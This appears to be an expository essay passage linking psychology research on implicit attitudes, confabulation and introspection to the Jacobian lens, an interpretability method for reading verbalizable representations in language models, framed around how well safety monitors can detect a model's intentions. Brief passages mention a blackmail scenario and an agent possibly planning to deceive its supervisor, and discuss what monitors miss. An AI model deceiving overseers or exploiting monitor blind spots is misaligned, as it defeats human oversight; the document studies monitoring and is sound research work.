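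The difference that remains after correcting for noise may not be a hidden attitude either, because a test can reliably measure something irrelevant. The best data on this come from *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026), a study designed jointly by researchers with opposing views. They gave 2,114 White Americans several indirect tests, questionnaires and laboratory tests of discrimination. In their model, implicit and explicit attitudes are separate and correlate at 0.41.

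Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) objects that the implicit factor in this model comes almost entirely from two versions of the IAT, and that the model assumes they have nothing in common except the attitude. People who are good at one version are probably good at the other for reasons unrelated to race. An alternative model that treats the IAT and a different indirect test as equally valid puts the correlation at 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.92. The estimate is very sensitive to the assumptions, but even in this critic's model the correlation is below 1, the value expected if there were only a single attitude.

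### Predicting who discriminates

If the IAT detects prejudice that people cannot report, it should predict behaviour that questionnaires miss. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues concluded in a 2009 meta-analysis that it does. IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.236 with behaviour involving Black and White people, compared with 0.117 for questionnaires.

Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, repeated the analysis with more studies and broader inclusion criteria. They found a correlation of 0.148 between the IAT and behaviour for race. Across race and ethnicity together, the IAT predicted behaviour about as well as questionnaires did, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.12 respectively. They also suspected that the questionnaires in these studies were poor, since earlier reviews of explicit prejudice had found correlations of about 0.25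 with behaviour.

In reply, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, traced most of the difference to the inclusion rules. Oswald's team had included 33 correlations with how people treated or judged White people, which nobody had expected the test to predict. Applying the 2009 rules to the same data raised the figure for race to 0.204. Greenwald and his colleagues also argued that small effects matter when they touch many people or affect the same person repeatedly. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, answered that in every one of these analyses, the IAT explains at most a small fraction of discrimination.

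The two camps' figures differ little in practice. If IAT scores and discriminatory behaviour both follow bell curves, a person with an above-median score has about a 55% chance of being above the median in discrimination when the correlation is 0.148, and about 58% when it is 0.236, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. An effect that size could add up across a country's hiring decisions, as Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argue, but it is of very little help in identifying which employers discriminate.

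The hidden-bias theory also predicts that implicit attitudes mostly affect behaviour that people don't control or notice. Oswald and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between IAT scores and subtle behaviour such as posture and displays of emotion, and the data were compatible with zero. Kurdi and colleagues used a larger dataset, 217 research reports covering 36,071 people, and found that the IAT predicted controlled and uncontrolled behaviour about equally well. It also made no difference whether participants realised that the study was about discrimination. Questionnaires, by contrast, predicted behaviour better when participants could control it and knew what the study was about.

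On average, the IAT and questionnaires each added a little predictive power beyond the other, with standardised effects of 0.14 and 0.11. Most of the individual studies had very low statistical power. Half had 40 participants or fewer, and a study of 40 people would detect an effect as small as Oswald's only 14% of the time.

The newest results favour self-report more clearly. In the joint study by Axt and colleagues, questionnaires explained about 45% of the variation in discrimination, and indirect tests explained about another 2.5%. Those percentages refer to an estimate of people's underlying tendency to discriminate, with measurement error removed, so they aren't comparable to the raw correlations above. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,108 studies on many topics, also found that implicit and explicit attitudes each had a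 small separate effect, and that the effect of explicit attitudes was larger.

Even the 2.5% may not be a separate influence. In *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, Feraco (2025) simulated 1,000 people who each have a single attitude that affects their behaviour, and measured that attitude with two noisy tests. Each test was related to behaviour only through the attitude. Both were still significant predictors in a regression, with coefficients of 0.19 and 0.10, because each helps to correct the other's noise. When Feraco added a general attitude to the model from the joint study, the separate contribution of the implicit measures was no longer significant. That reanalysis deserves less weight than the simulation because his model, as printed, has eight unknown quantities connecting the attitudes to discrimination and only six variances and covariances to determine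 them.

### Changing scores, and guessing them

Changing the associations measured by the IAT and seeing whether behaviour also changes is a better test of whether they cause anything than correlations, which can't settle the question. Researchers do much the same when they remove a concept from a model's activations. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures changed implicit scores, usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations, but produced only trivial changes in behaviour. Forscher and colleagues also found that the changes in scores did not account for the changes in behaviour.

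This is evidence against a strong causal role, but it is not conclusive. Most of the procedures were brief and took place in a single session. If the cause has only a small effect, a small change in it would be very hard to detect, particularly with a test this noisy.

People's predictions of their own IAT results provide more direct evidence against the claim that they cannot report these associations. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues described the IAT to participants and asked them to predict their results for five pairs of social groups before taking the tests. Participants were good at predicting which of their biases would be stronger and which weaker. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, by Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, reports accurate predictions in all 17 exact replications, and *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends the result to other implicit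 measures.

People who get the pattern of their scores right can still misjudge the level. Goedderz (2023) notes that the same participants systematically underestimated and mislabelled their scores, and that people are often surprised when they see them. A person might correctly sense that they react less warmly to one group than to another without thinking of the difference as a "moderate preference".

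People might also predict their implicit attitudes without introspection, by guessing from which groups their society looks down on or from what they consciously think of each group. To rule this out, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, created new attitudes in 4,448 people and pushed the implicit and explicit versions in opposite directions. People's predictions were then either unrelated to their actual implicit scores or accurate only when their two attitudes agreed. This is the strongest evidence that people cannot introspect on some implicit attitudes. However, these attitudes were only minutes old, and people may know more about reactions they have had for years.

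In their review *Implicit Social Cognition* (2020), Greenwald and Lai, who are sympathetic to the IAT, say only that people *may* be unaware of the attitudes that guide them.

### Explanations after the fact

The IAT concerns people's attitudes toward something. Older research on whether people know why they did something has found much larger effects.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical and laid out in a row. The share choosing each pair rose from left to right: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

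In another study, participants memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various products. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent, and across eight such cues the target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Participants explained their answers by saying things like "Tide is the best-known detergent". When researchers suggested that the words might have played a part, about a third agreed.

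Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain a choice they have made by working out what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would. They supported this with a study in which participants judged a job applicant and then rated how much various facts about her had affected their judgments. The participants' ratings closely matched those of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation, and for most of the judgments neither group was accurate.

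In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three trials per participant, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at once on 13% of the 354 usable trials, and on no more than 26% when suspicions voiced later were included.

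Explanations for the switched photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations for real choices. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

Their result is stronger evidence about people's explanations than about their choices. The man may have had a good reason for his original choice, and known it at the time, even though he gave a new one after the photographs were switched. Participants were also judging strangers' faces, which some saw for only two seconds, and their answers had no consequences.

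The clearest case of someone who *could not* have known the reason for his choice comes from brain surgery. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested P.S., a patient who had had this surgery. They showed a picture of a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. When he pointed to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but his left hemisphere, which had to produce the explanation, had not received the snowy scene. P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

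The correct answer would have been "I don't know." Psychologists use the term "confabulation" for a false account that the speaker believes. P.S. is one patient with an unusual brain, so his case can't show how often healthy people confabulate, but it does show that a fluent explanation is not evidence that the speaker has access to the cause.

### When people describe their thinking accurately

In a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that the task was unfair because the researchers could see the influence only by comparing groups, which no participant could do. If a cue raises target answers from 10% to 20%, about half the people who gave the target answer would have given it anyway, and they would be right to deny any influence. Similarly, in the stocking study, position could have turned an even split into the observed one by changing the choice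 of only about 21% of shoppers. It may have affected more, but we can't tell from the figures.

Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a different objection in 2014. Shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right and compared each pair with the best so far. If they tended to stick with the latest pair when they saw no difference, the right-hand pair would win often, but the immediate cause of each choice would be that comparison rather than position. A shopper who denied being influenced by position would then be telling the truth, because the question asked about the wrong cause. Shanks had found the same weakness in studies of implicit learning.

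K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon went further and tried to specify when verbal reports are accurate. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and a later book, they argued that people can report whatever they are attending to while they perform a task. A person multiplying 24 by 36 in their head can say "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two" as they go. Reports are most trustworthy when:

- the information passes through attention during the task
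- the person speaks at the time or immediately afterwards
- the instructions ask for the thoughts themselves, without asking the person to explain, justify or generalise

Verbal protocol analysis is based on these conditions. Speaking aloud might change people's thinking, so Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) examined 94 comparisons of people who did and didn't talk while working, with nearly 3,500 participants in all. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did (a correlation of −0.03), though it could slow them down. Asking people to explain their thoughts did change their performance, usually for the better.

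Nisbett and Wilson's studies broke most of these conditions by asking people, after the fact, about causes they may never have attended to. The two positions are more compatible than they first appear, because Ericsson and Simon accepted that practised skills and sudden recognition leave little in attention to report. A chess master may see a good move before having any thoughts that could explain it. A think-aloud report can also describe each thought accurately but omit what made one thought lead to another.

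A model's chain of thought comes before the answer, like thinking aloud, but often reads like a justification given after the fact. Researchers have tested it much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people, by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

### Three reasons for silence

People may fail to report an influence on their behaviour because they are unable to, because they were not asked well, or because they prefer not to say. These reasons have different consequences for anyone relying on the report, and psychologists have some ways to tell them apart.

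People can fail to report an attitude because they were asked the wrong question, and a better question can reveal this. Gawronski (2019) points out that implicit measures don't ask people about their attitudes, which doesn't show that people are unaware of them. In the six studies in Hahn and Gawronski's *Facing one's implicit biases*, participants predicted their reactions to pictures of minority groups. Afterwards, their stated preferences were closer to their IAT scores, and they were more willing to acknowledge being biased. Presumably, most had never been asked to notice those reactions before.

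If people are reluctant to report their attitudes, incentives to be honest should change what they report. Jason Nier (2005) led some participants to believe that the researchers could detect dishonest answers about race. Only in this group were stated attitudes related to IAT scores. However, Oswald and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which pressure to give acceptable answers did not affect the correlation between implicit and explicit measures.

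Inability to report is the hardest explanation to establish, because it is the only one that still holds when people are given both better questions and better incentives. P.S. was unable to report because the surgery had cut the route from what he saw to his speech. Among healthy people, the closest example is the artificial attitudes that Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris created.

Only a model's inability to verbalize something counts towards *u* in the miss-rate formula. If a model has a relevant verbalizable representation but doesn't write it down, because nothing prompted it to or because training discouraged it, a concept readout may still find the representation. Studies that count every omission as inability will therefore overestimate *u*.

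### How far unreported influences reach

Bargh and Hassin, in *Human Unconscious Processes In Situ*, argue that unconscious influences are pervasive in everyday life, meaning influences whose effects a person doesn't notice, even if they can see the source. Gawronski and Corneille (2024), in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, reviewed the evidence and found surprisingly little strong support for the idea that people are unaware of their attitudes, what caused them or how they affect behaviour. In a companion article, *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* (2024), they argue that asking people directly is usually the better way to measure what they think and feel.

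Psychologists have good evidence that people can know all the facts that went into a choice and still be wrong about which one mattered. This is a narrower claim than either the IAT's popular reputation or Nisbett and Wilson's title suggests. The shoppers could see where every pair of stockings lay but did not recognise that position had affected their choice. A monitor that reads a complete and truthful list of what an agent considered could likewise be wrong about which item mattered. There is much less evidence that healthy people have many attitudes they could not report under good questioning, or that such attitudes have much effect on what they do.

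The experiments also involved choices with very little at stake. When people choose between identical stockings or two unfamiliar faces, a slight influence can decide the outcome because nothing opposes it. The experiments don't show whether an influence that people cannot report could lead them to do something they had strong reasons to avoid, which is a question much closer to the concerns of safety monitoring.

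## How verbalizable representations are located in a model

Researchers can record every number a language model computes and rerun the model with some of them changed, but they still have to decide which numbers represent something the model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Wes Gurnee, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, proposes a method for this called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The estimate that more than 90% of a model's activity lies outside verbalizable form comes from this lens, so any errors in the lens carry over to the estimate.

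### From a small nudge to a list of words

The Jacobian matrix describes how small changes to *h*, the residual stream vector at one layer and one token position, affect the final layer. A small change to one coordinate of *h* passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final-layer vector at the same position and, through attention, at every later position. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size. Each entry in the matrix gives the change in one coordinate of a final-layer vector per unit of change in one coordinate of *h*.

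The Jacobian for a single text mixes a state's general tendency to make the model say a word with whatever that text happens to do with the state. Suppose a prompt contains the rule "if the animal is a spider, answer blue". In that prompt, a state that represents spiders pushes the model towards "blue", but it doesn't do so in general. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

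J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over texts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

A rule that holds in one text contributes almost nothing to this average. The link between the spider state and the word "spider" recurs in many texts, so it survives. There is one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last steps:

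lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, W_U is the fixed matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout. Each row of W_U J is the J-lens vector for one token, the direction at that layer that disposes the model to say that token.

A two-dimensional example, without the rescaling, shows how J can change which word scores higher. Let h = (1, 2), let J swap the two coordinates, and let the output directions be (1, 0) for "fake" and (0, 1) for "code". Then J h = (2, 1), so "fake" scores 2 and "code" scores 1, which softmax converts to 73% and 27%. Without J, "fake" would score 1 and "code" would score 2. The J-lens vector for "fake" at this layer is (0, 1), because the later layers turn that direction into (1, 0).

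Researchers can also use the same vectors to intervene on h. Ablating "fake" removes the component of h along (0, 1) and leaves (1, 0). Swapping "fake" with "code" exchanges the two components, so h becomes (2, 1) and "code" gets the higher score.

Ten text excerpts were enough for the lens to outperform older methods, and adding more brought only modest gains. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the Jacobian's magnitude is concentrated in a small share of position pairs. Many of these pair a position with itself, and others involve a few specific positions in the text. The paper proposes building the lens from only the strongest pairs and treating the rest as noise.

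Averaging also favours some kinds of state over others. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the lens selects for features that stay steady across tokens and behave consistently across contexts. In tests on open models, the lens found slowly changing features tied to the output better than other linear methods did. That should help a monitor detect an intention that lasts through a task. A state that appears for a single token, or that leads to different words in different texts, is more likely to disappear in the average.

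### What the older lenses show

The logit lens, an earlier and simpler tool, applies the unembedding matrix W_U directly to the activation, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the final layer. The tuned lens corrects for each layer, but its correction is trained to match the model's final prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on a question whose answer, "red", depended on an unstated intermediate step, Mars. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onward. It predicts outputs very well, which makes it poor at showing the steps that lead to them.

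The J-lens recovered known middle steps more often than either alternative on all six types of prompt tested. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and larger for tasks such as planning a rhyme. On the two-step questions, ablating a J-lens direction disturbed the model's output about twice as much as ablating the corresponding direction from another lens.

Gurnee and colleagues concede that the logit lens captures much of the same structure. In the newsletter article *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel concludes that the Jacobian hardly deserves to have the whole concept named after it. That is a fair complaint about novelty, but it is reassuring for monitoring that a cruder tool finds much of the same content, because the findings then depend less on one way of averaging.

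### Defining the J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has coordinates, so combining enough J-lens vectors in positive and negative amounts could reproduce any activation. Everything in the model would then count as verbalizable. To avoid this, the J-space includes only activations that can be built from a few J-lens vectors, at most *k*, each in an amount of zero or more. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that component.

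In the two-dimensional example with *k* = 1, the nearest point to (1, 2) is (0, 2), which consists only of "fake". This point accounts for four-fifths of the vector's squared length and leaves (1, 0) as the remainder. With *k* = 2, there is no remainder. The researchers call their choice of *k* "somewhat arbitrary" and usually use 25 or less. Any percentage for the J-space therefore depends partly on that choice.

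### Does the lens find what a model can report?

The lens selects directions by their effect on output words, so changing those directions should change what the model says. Tests are more useful when their results don't follow from how the lens was built.

Gurnee and colleagues first asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this across 14 categories, using replacement items that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. The swap brought the replacement into the top five answers in 88% of trials.

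They then built vectors for concepts without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each resulting vector into a J-space component, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

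| What the researchers swapped | Replacement reached the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% of trials |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

Also holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values reduced the 5% to zero, so the remainder's small effect had come from later layers copying the concept back into the J-space.

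The researchers rescaled all the swaps to the same size, although in the original concept vector the remainder is almost four times as long as the J-space component. The table therefore compares how effective the directions are at equal size and doesn't measure how much each part contributes in ordinary use. Some of the gap also results from how the parts were defined, because the remainder is what is left after removing the best-fitting word directions. Even so, most of what distinguishes one concept from another inside the model had almost no effect on which concept it named.

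Another experiment makes size an unlikely explanation. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it reported lightning only where its answer called for the detected thought. This worked for most of the concepts they tried. The J-space components of concept vectors worked nearly as well, but the remainders produced few reports even at several times the strength.

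The result also shows that a J-lens vector represents more than a tendency to say a word immediately. In a related test, the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The model's output contained only the sentence, copied correctly, but the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in the middle of the word "crookedly".

### How much it holds, and where

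To count the active concepts, the researchers kept adding J-lens vectors to their reconstruction of an activation until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. The count was near zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the middle ones. With that many vectors, the J-space never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explained, so its raw share would be somewhat higher.

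Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas. After the model read only the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers then gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which ones appeared among the top 25 tokens in any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any moment, and one or two in any single layer. When the words all came from one category, nearly the whole list appeared once the model had read the first few items, including words it had not yet read. When the category changed, the old words disappeared almost at once.

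A monitor may therefore read out a word that is only related to the concept the model is using. For example, "submarine" appeared although the list contained only animals. Similarly, "poison" could appear because an agent is reading about snakes.

The J-space carries this kind of content only between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers show the next token the model is about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues located these limits partly by checking where the same word stays at the top of the readout from one token to the next. In *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, Hoel objects that they drew the boundaries after the fact, which they admit about the upper one.

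An experiment that doesn't depend on the lens supports the lower boundary. The researchers fed the model blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". As they shifted the blend from one country to the other, the activation at that position changed smoothly in early layers. In layers from about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed close to the first country's activation and then jumped to the second's.

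### What the lens cannot name

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no single vector for a concept that takes several tokens to write. In the blackmail scenario, it showed the fragments "black" and "ext". A person can probably guess what they mean, but a program that searches for "blackmail" would find nothing.

Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" to address this. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word without using it. They then found the direction that best separated activations at the end of those passages from those before other words. This lens read "blackmail" directly. On questions with unstated middle steps of one to four tokens, the J-lens did much worse as the steps got longer, but the template lens did about equally well at every length. However, like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of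 the middle step, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

The "oracle lens" uses a second trained model to propose whole phrases. When a user mentioned having taken a dangerous dose of a painkiller, it produced "this dosage be toxic". Its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's activations. This figure isn't directly comparable with the J-space's 10%, because it comes from a different model and uses a rescaled measure of variance. But it suggests that a method not limited to single tokens could put some of the activity outside the J-space into words.

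A list of words also leaves out how the concepts are related. The relation is easy to guess for "spider", "legs" and "eight", but "user", "deceive" and "supervisor" could mean that an agent is planning to deceive its supervisor for the user's benefit, or that it has noticed the user deceiving the supervisor. Some word lists make no sense to anyone. The researchers have not measured how often this happens, or established whether the cause is noise, a concept with no single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise.

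The early layers are harder to assess. They may contain nothing the model could say, because at that stage the model is still identifying words and grammar. Or they may contain verbalizable content that the lens cannot read, because J is a single matrix that has to summarise the effect of nearly the whole network. The experiment with blended countries shows that something changes at 38% of the depth, but it doesn't rule out verbalizable content in earlier layers.

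### Not verbalizable, or only unread

An activation may therefore lie outside the J-space either because no question could get the model to put it into words, or because the model could report it but this particular lens has no vector for it. In the miss-rate formula, states that cannot be put into words count towards *u*, while states that only this lens misses reduce *s*. A better lens can raise *s* but cannot reduce *u*.

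One way to test whether a state is verbalizable is to inject it and ask the model what it detects. By that test, the remainders of the concept vectors were mostly not verbalizable. But the researchers compared them with J-lens vectors for the same concepts, so the result covers only concepts with single-token names. A concept like "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in material that an agent reads) may be fully reportable and still lie mostly outside the J-space.

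The J-lens vectors are probably only approximations, even for single words. Gurnee and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many learned features. In some layers, the features that best matched the J-space affected the next layer more than the J-lens vectors did. The researchers take this as a sign that those features are closer to the directions the model uses. If so, ablating a J-lens vector removes only part of a concept, and a behaviour that survives the ablation may still depend on a verbalizable representation.

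### One workspace or several routes?

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims:

- Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning (a privileged set).
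- Those representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters and what effects it has.
- The stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including specialised modules that all receive its contents.

Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the privileged set and only suggestive evidence for the stream. If everything the model can report passes through one shared mechanism, a monitor with a good enough readout of that mechanism could cover all of it. But if different kinds of content become reportable by separate routes, a lens that works for arithmetic might still miss some kinds of planning.

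The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between positions. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the middle layers that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. Switching them off cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers didn't reduce it. Butlin and colleagues reply that the scores used to choose these heads are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. They also point out that the lens is likely to pick out vectors with large internal effects. The influence of those vectors is therefore weak evidence that they belong to one system.

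Dehaene and Naccache, the global workspace theorists, were more impressed, but they asked for tests that psychologists use on people. They wanted evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing response that marks conscious perception in the brain. The sharp switch between blended countries, which Anthropic's team added after its first draft, is partial evidence of this. Dehaene and Naccache had also worried that 25 concepts was far more than the three or four items people can hold in mind, a gap that the word-list experiment reduced.

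They also suggested Jacoby's inclusion and exclusion task, which Persaud and Cowey had used with the blindsight patient GY. Anthropic's team gave Claude passages that implied a concept without naming it, such as one mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked it to name either the implied country or a different one. Ablating the "France" vector in the early part of the middle layers barely affected Claude's ability to name the country, but Claude gave the implied answer about five times as often when asked to avoid it. Claude therefore needed the early J-space representation to hold back the answer but not to give it. GY also tended to name the location he was supposed to avoid.

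The team also tested another of Dehaene and Naccache's suggestions, using sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache report no result for a third proposal, which tests whether a system notices a pattern in a whole sequence when it conflicts with the pattern from one item to the next. They also want to know whether the J-space represents the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge.

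Hoel, who was not among the invited commentators, argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. A monitor needs no claim about consciousness, only a lens that shows what is influencing the model's behaviour, and other researchers can test whether the lens does this on their own models.

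### Replications

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He was convinced that models have some internal space for storing intermediate results of their reasoning. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he used 25 short texts to rebuild the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller model with public weights.

| Test on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
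|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Distinct groups of layers | Present, but less clean |
| Multilingual prompts and typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success |
| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step |
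| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The last three rows matter most because they test whether silent reasoning passes through the J-space. In the two-step questions, related words such as "France" and "Paris" may have such similar directions that swapping one partly swaps the other. Nanda doubts that this explains the original results, because in Claude, swapping the middle step worked much better than swapping the answer in the layers where the middle step should matter. He thinks the failures on rhyme and arithmetic could come from mistakes in his team's setup or from a weaker model. For now, the replication supports using the lens to read some concepts in other models, but it gives much less support to the claim that their multi-step reasoning depends on the J-space.

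Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and to raise many false alarms. He would use it to generate hypotheses about strange behaviour, which would then need checking with other methods. The lens takes little enough compute to be practical for this. His team built a version for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight high-end chips, though they didn't check it very carefully.

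His team also found tokens for whole phrases in the readout, which the original paper had not. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens such as 什么意思 ("what does it mean"), and these appeared when the model processed ambiguous text, such as a line that could be prose or poetry. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model worse at recognising puns and continuing rhymes, although ablating them had little effect. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar states that a single-token lens cannot label. If he is right, a model's token vocabulary partly determines how much of its computation the lens can show.

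Other reproductions use smaller models. *JLence*, an independent project, rebuilt the method on a laptop from its description and ran it on Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. Its numerical checks confirm that the Jacobians are correct, but they don't test whether the readouts mean what they seem to mean.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) applied the lens to Minerva-7B, an Italian model. Minerva accepted a falsehood on 18 of 25 facts when the question took it for granted, but on only one to four when the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth. In 25 cases where the model accepted the falsehood although the lens still ranked the true answer highly, ablating the direction for the false word restored the correct answer 11 times. Ablating a random direction, or the direction for an unrelated word or the true word, did not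 restore it in any case. Directions taken directly from W_U, without the Jacobian, also worked, which supports Hoel's point about the logit lens.

The lens was less successful at detecting risk. Davide and Collovà compared Minerva's internal responses to risky prompts and to harmless versions of the same prompts, and found a statistically reliable difference in only two of 12 categories.

They also trained an activation probe to detect truth. It was 77% accurate a third of the way through the model, but removing its direction from the activations restored no correct answers. They conclude that information can be decodable from a model's activations without controlling what the model says. That may well be true, but this test is weak evidence for it. Removing a direction that represents truth would probably not make the model more truthful, even if the model was using that direction. A fairer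 test would push the activations towards truth along the probe's direction and check whether the answers improved.

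## Which computations run outside verbalizable representations

Researchers can find out which computations depend on verbalizable representations by changing those representations and seeing which tasks go wrong. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports such experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Automatic computation is processing that still works after the change.

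### One fact in four tasks

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text, or say whether the text switched languages partway through. The researchers swapped the J-lens direction for the true language with the direction for another language over the words of the question.

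When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's representations, the model identified a Spanish passage as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Asked for the currency used before the euro, it named the franc instead of the peseta. These answers followed the swap on essentially every trial. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

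The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks, although only two of them depended on that concept. A word in a readout is therefore weak evidence that the concept drives the model's behavior, and finding out whether it does requires an intervention.

The researchers made the swap only over the question, so the model could still look back at the unaltered Spanish text, which is probably how it kept writing Spanish. The experiment shows that continuing the text doesn't require the language's name at the point of the question, but it doesn't rule out a role for verbalizable representations while the model was reading the passage. The tasks do differ, though, because the model could also look back at the same text when it answered "French".

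### A count that never appears in the lens

In text with lines of fixed width, a model has to keep track of how long the current line is to know where to break it. Gurnee and colleagues used eleven such passages, again with different tasks. This is what happened with one of them when they swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties:

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Before the swap | After the swap |
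|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks at about the right place | No change |
| Give the line's length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other passages showed the same pattern. The most numbers appeared in the lens during the first-letter task, even though the model never had to output one. Unlike the line-break task, the first-letter task required the model to pass the count to a second operation.

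In the line-break example, information controls what the model does but leaves no trace in a readout, which is what *u* measures in the miss-rate formula. Yet the model could report the same information when asked, much like people in psychology experiments who could describe an attitude once they were asked the right question. This suggests that a monitor could learn more by questioning the model, but the question changes the computation. If numbers appear in the lens after a question about line length, they may not have been there while the model was choosing where to break the line.

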